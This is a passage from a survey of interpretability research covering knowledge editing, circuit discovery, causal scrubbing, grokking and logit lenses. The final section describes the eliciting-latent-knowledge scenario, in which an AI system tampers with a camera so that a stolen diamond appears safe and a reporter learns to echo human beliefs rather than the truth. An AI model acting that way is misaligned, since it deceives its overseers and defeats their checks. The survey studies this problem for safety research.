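ROME scored above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict, and much of the 94.7% presumably reflects the failure at the last layer. The finding doesn't depend on that measure, though. It also held for reworded prompts and similar subjects, for GPT-2 XL, for a second dataset and for other editing methods. They also designed an editing task to resemble tracing as closely as possible, in which the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite noise on the subject. Tracing then explained about 3% more of the variation, still far less than the choice of layer.

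Hase and colleagues explain this by suggesting that many layers could store a fact and some happen to do so. Information builds up gradually in the residual stream, and an edit at one layer can override what other layers have added. Meng and colleagues had similarly suggested that any middle MLP could store any fact equally well, based on a finding that changing the order of a transformer's layers makes little difference. Hase and colleagues cite the opposite finding, that swapping layers arbitrarily does great damage, and leave the puzzle unresolved.

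Tracing still shows where the model carries information about the subject while it processes a prompt, and the finding that the MLPs at the last subject token play a role still holds. ROME also works better on average at that token than at others. But if an edit at layer 6 can change a fact that tracing places at layer 18, a successful edit is weak evidence of where the fact was stored. Many earlier studies had checked their findings with the same kind of test, changing the part they had identified and seeing whether the model's behaviour changed.

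### Implied facts and later methods

Changing a fact should also change whatever follows from it, and ROME partly achieves this. After an edit changed the Eiffel Tower's location in GPT-J to Rome, the model generated directions from Berlin that ended at "Rome Centrale" and text that placed the tower across from the Vatican. The new value probably brings in much of what the model associates with Rome.

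An edit does not carry over to some related statements. Meng and colleagues found that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. This is because the edit takes effect when the model produces the key for the subject, the Space Needle, and a prompt that asks for Seattle's landmark does not contain the subject. Edited models also make up facts. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL credited him with the first vaccine. Meng and colleagues described ROME as a tool for studying how models store knowledge and as unsuited to large-scale use. They also warned that people could use such edits to plant misinformation.

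ROME's successors are designed for practical editing. MEMIT, by Meng, Bau, Belinkov and others, changes many facts at once and spreads each update over several layers. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) tested ROME and MEMIT with two newer methods, PMET and AlphaEdit, and described such methods as building on the finding that early and middle MLPs recall facts. It also used causal tracing on its own two-layer model to justify editing the first layer. Hase and colleagues had shown nearly two years earlier that tracing is a poor guide to which layer to edit, and trying the edit at each layer would have been a better guide.

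In 2026, Barez and colleagues still discuss editing based on localisation as a possible safety tool, alongside methods for erasing a concept from a model. Erasure is probably more useful for safety, because a developer may want a model to lose dangerous knowledge. But when Hase and colleagues tried to erase facts, tracing was hardly any better at predicting which edits would work, even though knowing a fact's location ought to help most with erasure.

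## A circuit for choosing the right name, and how to test such explanations

Causal tracing showed roughly where a fact was located in a model, but left out most of the steps between the prompt and the answer. In late 2022, Redwood Research, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy funded, tried to explain those steps for one small task. It also published a stricter method for testing such explanations. Partly because of the results, its researchers abandoned interpretability within months.

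In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. According to Bau Lab's course page *Circuit Discovery*, Kevin Wang was a first-year student at Harvard who did the work at Redwood. Universities rarely hire anyone so junior to lead a project like this, so Redwood's funding probably made a real difference.

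### The task and its score

The team's main example is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. They generated many such sentences by filling 15 templates with random first names, places and objects. They chose the task partly because a short procedure solves it: list the names so far, drop any that occurs twice, and output the remaining one.

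The score for a sentence is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the other name. It averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences. Probabilities are proportional to e raised to the logits, so "Mary" was typically about 35 times as probable as "John". The right name was more probable than the other name in 99.3% of sentences, but its average probability was 49% because other words can also follow "to".

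### Seven classes of heads

The proposed circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, although the conference version of *Interpretability in the Wild* gives the number as 28. The table shows what the 26 heads do in the example.

| Class | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | At "went", record that the token before it was "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and record its position |
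| Induction heads | 4 | At the second "John", attend to "went", which also gives away the position of the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At "to", attend to the second "John" and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | At "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 2 | At "to", attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Take over if the name movers are missing |

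On average, the name movers gave 59% of their attention to the right name. To test whether they copy whichever name they attend to, the team took the residual stream at a name, multiplied it by a head's OV matrix and looked at the resulting logits. For each name mover, the name was among the top five logits in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head. The negative name movers do almost the same thing in reverse. Wang and colleagues guessed that this keeps the model from being too confident when it is wrong, which training penalises heavily.

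The S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) pass on which name is repeated and where it first occurred. To separate the two, the team copied these heads' outputs from altered sentences into the original run. Some of the altered sentences had random names in the same places, and in others the first two names had swapped places. A simple formula fits the results fairly well:

score ≈ 2.31p + 0.99n

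Here p is 1 if the position information is right and −1 if it is reversed. The value of n is 1 if the name is right, 0 if it is random and −1 if it is reversed. With the position reversed and the name right, the formula gives −1.32. The measured score was −0.99, so the model now rated "John" as the more likely name. The model's choice depends more on the position of the repeated name than on the name itself.

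Induction heads usually help a model continue a repeated pattern, but in this circuit the model unexpectedly uses their output to locate the first "John". Testing a head on repeated random tokens therefore isn't enough to show what a model uses it for in ordinary sentences.

### How path patching traces a route

The team found these heads by working backwards from the output. Ordinary activation patching was too blunt for this, because a change to one head affects every later component that reads its output. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, which changes only what one head sends to a chosen receiver:

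1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, and record the activations from both.
2. Run the original sentence again. Hold every head at its original output except the sender, which gets its output from the altered sentence. Let the MLPs recompute.
3. Record what the receiver would compute in this run. The receiver might be the queries of the name movers, for example.
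4. Run the original sentence once more, give the receiver the recorded value, and let everything after it run as usual. The fall in the score shows how much that route matters.

With the logits as the receiver, three late heads, the name movers, stood out as helping the right answer. The team then used the name movers' queries as the receiver and found the S-inhibition heads. Tracing what those heads read led to the duplicate-token and induction heads, and then to the previous-token heads.

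The researchers removed all three name movers at once to see whether they had missed any. The score fell by only 5%. Heads that had previously contributed little began copying the name, and the negative name movers worked against it less. The team kept eight of these replacements as backup name movers, using a cut-off they admitted was arbitrary. Four behaved much like name movers, but the others were more varied, and one paid more attention to "John". The team suspected that the backups arose from dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so encourages it to develop backups, but did not test this.

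Backup heads are a problem for any study that measures a component's importance by removing it. The name movers do most of the copying in the intact model, but someone who saw only the 5% figure might conclude that they hardly matter.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues kept its heads and overwrote the outputs of all the others. Overwriting them with zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later layers rely on a head's usual output. They therefore used each head's average output over sentences from the same template with three different names. This preserves the grammar but removes the information that a name is repeated.

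Faithfulness measures how close the circuit's average score, when run alone, is to the full model's. The circuit scored 0.46 lower than the model's 3.56, achieving 87% of the model's score.

A circuit can be faithful and still leave out half of the mechanism. Suppose a model has two heads, each able to produce a score of 3 alone, and the circuit includes only one. The circuit scores 3, like the model. But if researchers remove that head from both, the circuit drops to 0 and the model stays at 3. Completeness therefore requires that for every set K of parts of the circuit, this gap is small:

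|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

There were far too many sets to try them all, so the team tested random sets and whole classes of heads, and found only small gaps. They then built up K step by step to make the gap as large as possible, and found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original score. This meant the circuit was incomplete by the team's own test. The sets that produced these large gaps mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers couldn't explain why they had such an effect.

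Minimality means that every part of the circuit is needed. To test this, the team looked, for each part, for a set of other parts whose removal made that part matter. Every part passed, some by as little as 1% of the original score.

Faithfulness is weak evidence that a circuit is a good explanation. The team built a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads, and its gap to the full model was only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit. Anyone who relied on faithfulness alone would have preferred the worse explanation. The simpler circuit did worse when the team removed random sets or whole classes of heads, although the search found equally large gaps in both circuits.

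The circuit also helped the team predict a mistake. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. The team put a short sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the part that introduces John and Mary and the part in which John gives something away. The right answer was still "Mary", but the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% without the extra sentence and 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated "John" instead. Wang and colleagues conceded that someone could have found the weakness without the circuit. They also saw the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary", which their account did not cover.

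The MLPs are the largest gap in the explanation. Removing any one MLP after the first layer did little harm, but removing all the later ones together left the model unable to do the task. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that some researchers want to reserve the word "mechanistic" for explanations of the whole causal path from input to output. The circuit for choosing names comes closer to that than the account of induction heads did, but it doesn't explain the whole path because it leaves out the MLPs. Even so, in *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, Nanda thought it was perhaps only the third well-understood circuit in a real model.

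### Causal scrubbing

Until then, each team had devised its own checks. In Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed a general method. It uses a hypothesis about a network to list changes that should make no difference if the hypothesis is right, and then makes them all at once.

Suppose a network takes three numbers and reports whether the first or the second is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that component A checks the first number, B checks the second, D combines their answers, and C is irrelevant. The test works as follows:

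1. Write the hypothesis as a diagram and match each part of it to a component of the network.
2. Choose an input, such as (5, 6, 7). Starting from the output and working backwards, replace each relevant component's activation with one from another input that should give that component the same answer. For example, A can take its activation from (8, 0, 4), because 8 is also greater than 3.
3. Replace everything that the hypothesis calls irrelevant with activations from random inputs. This includes C, and also any effect of the second and third numbers on A.
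4. Repeat this for many inputs and compare the network's loss with its normal loss.

If the hypothesis is right, the loss should stay about the same, but if C was helping, its random activations will make the answers worse. Chan and colleagues preferred random activations to zeros or averages because they keep the usual variety of values and remove only their connection to the current input.

They first tried this on a small network that judges with 99.99% accuracy whether a string of up to 40 brackets is balanced. They believed two of its heads checked whether the string begins with "(" and contains equal numbers of "(" and ")". A third head checked for brackets that close before they open. The string "())(" passes the first two heads' check but fails the third's.

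The researchers set the network's normal loss at 100% and its loss with shuffled answers at 0%. Their account of what the three heads check recovered 88% of the performance when they added an account of how the first two get their information, 84% when they instead added an account of the third head's inputs, and 72% when they added both. Performance fell as the hypothesis became more specific, so some of the details were wrong.

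Even the 72% figure makes the explanation look better than it is. The loss in that test was 1.22. About 26% of the strings were balanced, and a network that ignored the brackets and gave every string that probability would have a loss of only 0.57. The result looks better on the researchers' scale because shuffling the answers of a very confident network gives a loss of 4.30.

They also tested the standard account of induction heads in a two-layer model and found that it recovered just 35% of the performance. They raised this to 86% by letting the head match three consecutive tokens instead of one, allowing more information from the first layer into its queries and values, and treating three first-layer heads separately. The basic account was a reasonable start, but it left out details that most of the performance depended on.

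A bad explanation can also pass causal scrubbing. The test does not distinguish between two features that always occur together in the data, and it can overrate an explanation that leaves out parts that push the model away from the right answer, such as the negative name movers. It can also be slow, because the number of paths through a network grows very quickly with depth.

Geiger's group at Stanford had been using a similar method since 2020, swapping activations to test hypotheses. According to Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, the group developed the theory over the next two years and applied it to images as well as language. The two methods differ in detail, but both involve exchanging parts of a network's computation and checking whether the network then behaves as a simpler algorithm predicts.

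### Automatic searches and disputed scores

Finding the name circuit took a lot of manual work. Arthur Conmy, one of its discoverers, and several colleagues automated part of the process in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). Their algorithm, ACDC, treats the model as a graph whose connections carry information between heads and MLPs. It works backwards from the output, replacing the activation at each connection with one from an altered prompt and measuring how much the model's predictions change. If the change is below a threshold, ACDC deletes the connection. The remaining connections form the circuit.

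*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) credits ACDC with rediscovering complete circuits, including this one, without human help. The original ACDC paper claimed only that the method recovered most of a circuit previously found by hand. ACDC also doesn't explain what each remaining part does, so a person still has to work out that one head copies names and another marks duplicates.

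An automatic search also needs a reliable score to optimize. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had tested their results in the same way. The studies differed in whether they overwrote whole heads or single connections, whether they replaced activations with averages or with activations from another prompt, and whether they damaged a normal run or tried to repair a corrupted one.

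These choices change what a score means. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections between heads but tested it by keeping or overwriting whole heads, so the heads they kept could still pass information to each other along connections outside the circuit. Miller and colleagues found that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to such differences, and that the best circuit for a task depends partly on how researchers remove everything else. Published scores are therefore comparable only when the methods match, and a high score supports a circuit only under the method that produced it.

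*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) applied formal statistical tests to six published circuits and found another kind of fault. Two of the circuits were larger than they needed to be, since removing 20% of their connections had little effect on how well they approximated the model.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark of 2025 addressed the lack of common standards by scoring competing methods on the same models and tasks, including this name-choosing task. This makes comparisons fairer, but the right way to remove components still depends on the purpose. In 2026, Barez and colleagues still described the field's standards as evolving and proposed a common framework for evaluating explanations along five dimensions.

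The task remains popular. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) used it to study why GPT-2 small gets some prompts wrong, about a fifth of them by the paper's measure. But the circuit is now so well known that it is a poor test for AI agents that do interpretability research. When *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) asked GPT-5 about the circuit, it described the main classes of heads from memory and wrongly credited the discovery to Anthropic.

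### Why Redwood's researchers moved on

Redwood also applied causal scrubbing to the name circuit. Buck Shlegeris, who had worked on both projects, later called the results mediocre. In a January 2024 comment on Redwood's post, Shlegeris wrote that the project's main contribution had been its negative results, which led the team to give up interpretability a few months later. Shlegeris suspected that one reason few others had adopted the method was that it makes explanations look bad, "because they actually are unimpressive". A reply in the same discussion gave an exception, an explanation of modular arithmetic in a small network that had held up well.

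Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues (2023) set out the wider disagreement in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a written dialogue. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood argued that an explanation of a large model would have to cover about 99% of its performance, because much of what a model gets right in ordinary text is easy, such as basic grammar. He roughly estimated that an explanation of GPT-4 that recovered less than 98% of its advantage over simple word statistics would perform only as well as GPT-3.5. An explanation that recovered 90% might therefore cover only abilities that weaker and less worrying models already had.

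Like Segerie, Greenblatt doubted that interpretability could rule out deception, partly because the deceptive part could be in whatever the explanation left out. Greenblatt still thought the field deserved some resources but wanted researchers to try their methods on practical problems and compare them with simpler tools such as probes.

Neel Nanda called the comparison with GPT-3.5 "a compelling point" and agreed that the field's methods were not yet useful in practice. But he thought explaining an important part of a model could be enough. He thought GPT-4's safety-relevant advantages probably lay in a few crucial places, and that researchers might find them by studying a particular behaviour. He also suspected that some of the missing performance came from the tests, since even careful replacements put a model into states it would never normally reach.

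His best example of an explained component was one of the two negative name movers, which Callum McDougall, Conmy and Cody Rushing had studied in the MATS training programme with Nanda as mentor. They found that when the model is about to repeat a word from earlier in the text, this head lowers that word's logit. This accounted for 77% of the head's effect on ordinary text, or 30% to 40% with a more specific version of the explanation. Nanda's critics replied that the explanation was far from complete, but it improved on Wang and colleagues' guess about what the head was for, and it held for text in general instead of 15 templates.

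In the comments, Rohin Shah defended the search for circuits, arguing that it still works on particular behaviours of large models. But he accepted that even for these behaviours, researchers do not reach 99% if they want a circuit small enough to be meaningful.

Opinion has since moved towards the critics on whether models can be fully explained, but not on whether the field is worth pursuing. Dario Amodei has written that recent breakthroughs convinced him that "we are now on the right track". Nanda told Wiblin in July 2025 that he no longer hoped to reverse engineer models completely, and saw interpretability as one useful tool among many. In a later talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he said his team now chooses problems connected to specific safety goals and measures its progress on those, which is close to what Greenblatt had asked for.

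## A network that learned modular addition

An explanation of a very small network held up better than Redwood's. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a one-layer transformer adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by 113. They then used this result to explain an apparently sudden jump in the network's ability.

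The paper lists Neel Nanda, Tom Lieberum and Jess Smith as independent researchers, and Lawrence Chan and Jacob Steinhardt as being at the University of California, Berkeley. It thanks Anthropic's interpretability team, especially Chris Olah, for mentoring Nanda. Nanda wrote in *Interlude* that he had left Anthropic a few months before he published the first results, and was "poking around at some independent research". Open Philanthropy recommended a $70,000 grant for his independent interpretability work, but the paper acknowledges no grant, so it is unclear whether the money paid for any of this project.

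### Memorising first, generalising much later

Power, Burda and colleagues had discovered the puzzle at OpenAI and described it in *Grokking* (2022). They trained small transformers to fill in tables of arithmetic modulo 97, which keeps only the remainder after division by 97. The networks received the numbers as unrelated symbols, with no indication that 8 comes after 7. In one run, a network trained on half of the division table got nearly all of that half right within 1,000 steps. It did little better than chance on the other half until about 100,000 steps, and needed close to a million to get nearly all of it right. Power and colleagues called this late generalisation grokking.

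They also found that weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, more than halved the training data a network needed compared with most other adjustments.

Nanda and colleagues trained a network to do addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network had four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons, and read inputs such as "60 70 =". It soon got every training pair right, but its accuracy on the other pairs approached 100% only after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data.

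### Addition by rotation

Since 60 + 70 = 130, the right answer modulo 113 is 17. The network finds it by turning numbers into angles, much as people add hours on a clock. For a frequency k, it places each number a at the angle 2πka/113 and represents that angle by its cosine and sine. With k = 14, one of the frequencies the network used, 60 lands at 156.1° and 70 at 242.1°. The cosine and sine are −0.914 and 0.405 for 60, and −0.468 and −0.884 for 70. Two identities from school trigonometry then give the cosine and sine of the combined angle:

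cosine of the sum = (−0.914)(−0.468) − (0.405)(−0.884) = 0.79

sine of the sum = (0.405)(−0.468) + (−0.914)(−0.884) = 0.62

These belong to the angle 38.2°, which is where 17 lies on the same circle.

The identities require multiplication, and most parts of a transformer only add. But an attention head multiplies what it reads from each token by an attention weight. In two of the four heads, the weights and what the head read were waves of the same frequency, so their output contained the necessary products. The other two heads mostly amplified the input. The MLP neurons then helped combine the products.

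In the last step, the output weights score every possible answer c:

cos(2π × 14(a + b − c)/113) = 0.79 cos(2π × 14c/113) + 0.62 sin(2π × 14c/113)

This score reaches its maximum of 1 at c = 17. But 25 scores 0.998, because it is 8 steps further on and 8 × 14 = 112, which is almost exactly one full cycle of 113. A single frequency therefore hardly separates the two. The network adds up the scores from five frequencies, and these are the results if all five count equally:

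| Answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| 33 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

All five waves peak together only at the right answer. The next-highest answers, 33 and 1, are each 16 steps from the right answer and score 2.4 points lower. With k = 14 alone, the right answer scores less than 0.002 higher than 25.

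### The evidence for this account

Nanda and colleagues first examined the weights using a Fourier transform, which rewrites a pattern as a sum of waves. The vectors for the numbers contained only six of the 56 possible frequencies to any real extent, and the later parts of the network used five of those. The weights from the MLP neurons to the logits consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. The remainder made up less than 0.55% of the size of these weights.

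The MLP's activations fitted the pattern too. Along each of the ten directions, a single wave in a + b accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation in the activations. A formula with just one frequency also explained over 85% of the variation in 433 of the 512 individual neurons.

The team then removed parts of the computation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. Removing only the ten directions from the MLP's output raised the loss to 5.27, which is higher than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

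The collapse without the ten directions is much stronger evidence than the 70% improvement, because the loss was already only 0.00000024 before that improvement and the network was already getting the answers right. Few other explanations of a trained network cover so much of what it does, although Nanda later wrote that the team didn't fully understand some details of even this model.

Four more networks, which differed only in their random starting weights, used the same method with three or four frequencies each, mostly different ones. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), frequencies compete within each neuron of a two-layer network, and the winner depends on how strong and how well aligned each one happens to be at the start.

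### What happened before the jump

Once they knew which frequencies the finished network used, Nanda and colleagues could go back through its training and measure two things. Restricted loss is the loss when only those frequencies remain in the logits, so it measures how well the rotation method works on its own. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are missing, so it measures how well the network can still do from memory. Together they divide training into three phases:

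| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Low | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

For 8,000 epochs the network gradually built the rotation method and relied less on memory, but the training and test loss didn't show this change. Its test results stayed poor because what it had memorised still interfered with its answers to new pairs. The results improved once weight decay had removed most of the memorised part, which needed larger weights than the rotation method did.

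Further runs support this role for weight decay. Networks trained with less of it took much longer to grok, and those trained without any form of regularisation didn't grok at all. With enough training data, the delay disappeared, and training and test loss fell together.

Nanda and colleagues hoped that measures like these could help predict dangerous abilities in larger models. That is still a long way off, because they needed the fully trained network to know which frequencies to track. They acknowledged that they could not predict when the jump would come, and that their measures applied only to this kind of task.

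### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested whether similar networks always learn the same method, which they called the clock. For addition modulo 59, they found the clock in a standard one-layer transformer. They then held the attention weights constant, so the heads could no longer multiply. The network still placed the numbers on circles, but it added them in a different way. An Open Philanthropy gift supported one of the researchers, Jacob Andreas.

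This second method uses the point halfway between the two numbers. On a clock face, 1 and 3 add up to 4, and the point halfway between them lies towards 2. The same is true of 12 and 4. For 10 and 6, which also make 4 on a clock, the halfway point lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. The halfway points of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, and each sum has its own line. The network has to find the line closest to a given point, like finding the right slice of a pizza. This requires absolute values, which ReLU neurons can compute easily, instead of multiplication.

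The pizza method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The halfway point between 11 and 5 is the centre, which lies on every line. Its score for an answer is the clock's score multiplied by a factor that shrinks to zero for such pairs:

|cos(πk(a − b)/59)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/59)

When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle in the network with fixed attention, this formula explained 99% of the variation in its logits, compared with 75% for the clock formula. The network makes up for the weakness by using several circles. It got 33% of answers right with one circle, 91% with three and 100% with six.

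As the researchers gradually restored normal attention, networks switched quite sharply from the pizza to the clock. Many networks used neither method, since only 34% of those with one layer arranged their numbers in circles, and the share was between 6% and 12% for those with two to four layers. The researchers' standard for a circle was strict, so some of the others may have come close. The researchers left the remaining methods for later study.

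The clock algorithm is still the right explanation of the network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed. But an auditor could not assume that another network uses it just because that network performs the same task equally well.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) looked for a more general description covering the different methods. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) summarises this description as an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders after several divisions. Roughly, each frequency narrows the answer down to a few candidates, such as 17 and 25 for k = 14, and the frequencies together leave only one.

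### A dispute over permutations

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, tried to extend the explanation to a much larger family of operations. Bilal Chughtai did the research with support from the MATS programme. The main example was the 120 permutations, or reorderings, of five objects. Given two permutations, the network had to predict the single permutation that results from carrying out one after the other.

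Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network turns both permutations into matrices, multiplies them, and gives the highest score to the permutation that matches the product. Addition modulo 113 is then a special case in which the matrices describe rotations. Two sets of matrices explained 85% of the variation in the logits, and removing the corresponding directions ruined the network's performance. Networks with different random starts learned different sets of matrices, so the team concluded that only the general method was universal.

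In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in a trivial case where the matrices are single numbers. In their account, many neurons test whether a simple fact is true, such as whether the combined permutation sends object 1 to place 5. Such a neuron adds one number for the first permutation to another for the second, and the two cancel if and only if the fact is true. Five objects and five places give 25 such facts, which together identify the permutation.

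Much of the original evidence fits both accounts. Stander and colleagues proved that a network checking such facts would also produce logits that correlate with the matrix scores. Many of the same weights also matter under both accounts, so removing them damages the network whichever account is right.

They therefore looked for tests that could distinguish the two accounts. If all that matters is whether the numbers cancel, the network should work better with absolute values than with ReLU, which sets negative totals to zero. It did, which the matrix account does not predict. Reversing the sign of both numbers left accuracy at 100%, while reversing only one reduced it to zero.

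These results make the second account more convincing. The authors thank Nanda, whose work they were criticising, for telling them not to hold back for fear of offending him. The two teams disagreed even though both had a tiny network, a well-understood task and every possible input, which is worrying for research on larger models. However, the disagreement doesn't directly threaten the account of addition modulo 113. Stander's explanation depends on smaller groups inside the full group of permutations, and addition modulo 113 has none except trivial ones because 113 is prime.

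*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) showed that a network trained on modular multiplication uses the clock. Multiplication had also seemed to need a different explanation, because networks trained on it appeared to use every frequency at once, but this was a result of analysing the numbers in the wrong order. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3², 6 is 3³ and 5 is 3⁵, so one can multiply 2 by 6 by adding the exponents 2 and 3, which gives 3⁵, or 5. When the analysis ordered the numbers by exponent, only a few frequencies remained. Power and colleagues had already pointed out in 2022 that multiplication and addition of this kind look the same to a network that sees only symbols.

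### How large language models add

Nanda later reviewed his own write-up, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, and said that people often overrate the result. The model was small and the task clean, which made the work unusually easy. He thought the result was valuable mainly because it proved that researchers can reverse engineer an unexpected algorithm from a trained network, and he found the algorithm itself much less interesting.

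The algorithm is nevertheless relevant to large language models, which also represent numbers as waves. *Close enough?* (2026), an investigation of multiplication errors, reviews the evidence. In 2024, Zhou and colleagues found that MLP layers use slow waves to estimate the size of an answer, while attention layers use fast waves for modular arithmetic. For 36 + 59, an estimate in the nineties and a last digit of 5 would be enough to give 95. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that models place numbers on a helix and add two numbers by building the helix for their sum. The helix combines circles with a straight line that represents size.

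*Convergent Evolution* (2026) trained models on addition from scratch and found that whether this structure develops depends on how the models split numbers into tokens. If an answer takes up several tokens, the model has to compute each one as a sum modulo 1,000, and circles develop. If the whole answer fits into one token, other methods also work, and whether circles develop depends on the optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights.

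Language models can also use these waves differently from the small network. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, calculates with hours, days and months. To find the month eight months after October, Llama adds 10 and 8 in base 10 to get 18, then converts 18 to the sixth month, June. A rotation with a period of 12 would give the answer in a single step. Llama uses the same addition mechanism for all three kinds of problem, and the researchers traced part of this mechanism to 28 neurons. They caution that other models may work differently.

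## Reading what a language model knows from its activations

Working out a network's algorithm, as Nanda and colleagues did for modular addition, is slow, and the result may not hold for another network. Other researchers tried to read a model's activations without explaining how the model computes them. They first tried to identify the word a model was about to predict. Later they looked for signs that a model represents a statement as true, and most recently they have trained models to describe activations in ordinary sentences.

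### The prediction after each layer

A transformer uses a matrix to turn its final residual stream into logits. In *interpreting GPT*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020) also applied this matrix after earlier layers, a method called the logit lens. The token with the highest logit at a given layer is roughly what the model would predict if it stopped there.

The first test ran the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, on the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", an early guess was "oreceptor", which would make "autoreceptor". Later layers replaced it with the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", the guess was first "million" and finally a comma, but the right answer was "billion". In general, the early layers gave nonsense or words of the right grammatical type. By the middle layers, the final answer was often among the top few guesses, and the remaining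 layers refined the order.

The lens does not show everything a model has stored. One text contained the phrase "when people say plasma" once and ended with "when people say". GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma" as the next word, but it became the lens's top prediction only in the very last layers. The model seems to have copied the word late from the earlier position, where traces of it had stayed unusually strong.

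The logit lens works because each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it, so directions tend to keep their meaning from one layer to the next. But models don't have to preserve these meanings, and *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Furman and colleagues, 2023) found that the logit lens failed on several models. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it showed nothing interpretable before layer 21. The paper's tuned lens learns a separate translation for each layer, made up of a matrix and a constant vector, that brings the translated prediction as close as possible to the model's final output. It gave readable predictions in GPT-Neo's earlier layers too. But a translation trained this way can learn to jump ahead to the final answer, and Barez and colleagues cite evidence that the tuned lens skips intermediate steps more than the logit lens does.

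Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens in 2026. It estimates how a small change in the residual stream at one layer would affect the final layer, at the current position and all later ones, averaged over many prompts. This shows which words the activations make more likely at any later point, not just which word comes next. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, the readings were most informative between about 38% and 92% of the way through the layers. Like the other lenses, it reads one token at a time, so "photo" might stand for a photograph or for the first piece of "photoperiodism".

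All three lenses show what a model is likely to output. If it is about to repeat a popular myth, they will show the myth emerging as its prediction, even if the model also represents the truth somewhere.

### The guarded vault

A model's answers are hardest to check when it has information that the people asking lack. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) described this problem for the Alignment Research Center, which works on the theory of AI safety. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. A predictor forecasts what the camera will show after a series of actions, and the system chooses actions whose forecasts look good to people. Many of these plans are too complicated for anyone to follow. One of them might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the forecast would still show a diamond on its pedestal.

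To forecast that picture correctly, the predictor must in some sense represent the fact that the camera would show something false. Christiano and colleagues wanted to train a reporter, an extra output on the same network, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can supply reliable answers only in simple cases, so the obvious plan is to train the reporter on those and hope that it also answers honestly in hard ones.

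Two kinds of reporter would do equally well in this training. A direct translator answers with what the predictor has inferred, while a human simulator answers with what a person would believe after watching the video.

| Situation | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe and visible | Yes | Yes |
| A thief visibly takes the diamond | No | No |
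| The diamond is gone, but the camera still shows it | No | Yes |

People can label only the first two situations correctly, and there the reporters give the same answers, so training does not favour the translator. If people sometimes mislabel these situations, training favours the simulator, because it makes the same mistakes.

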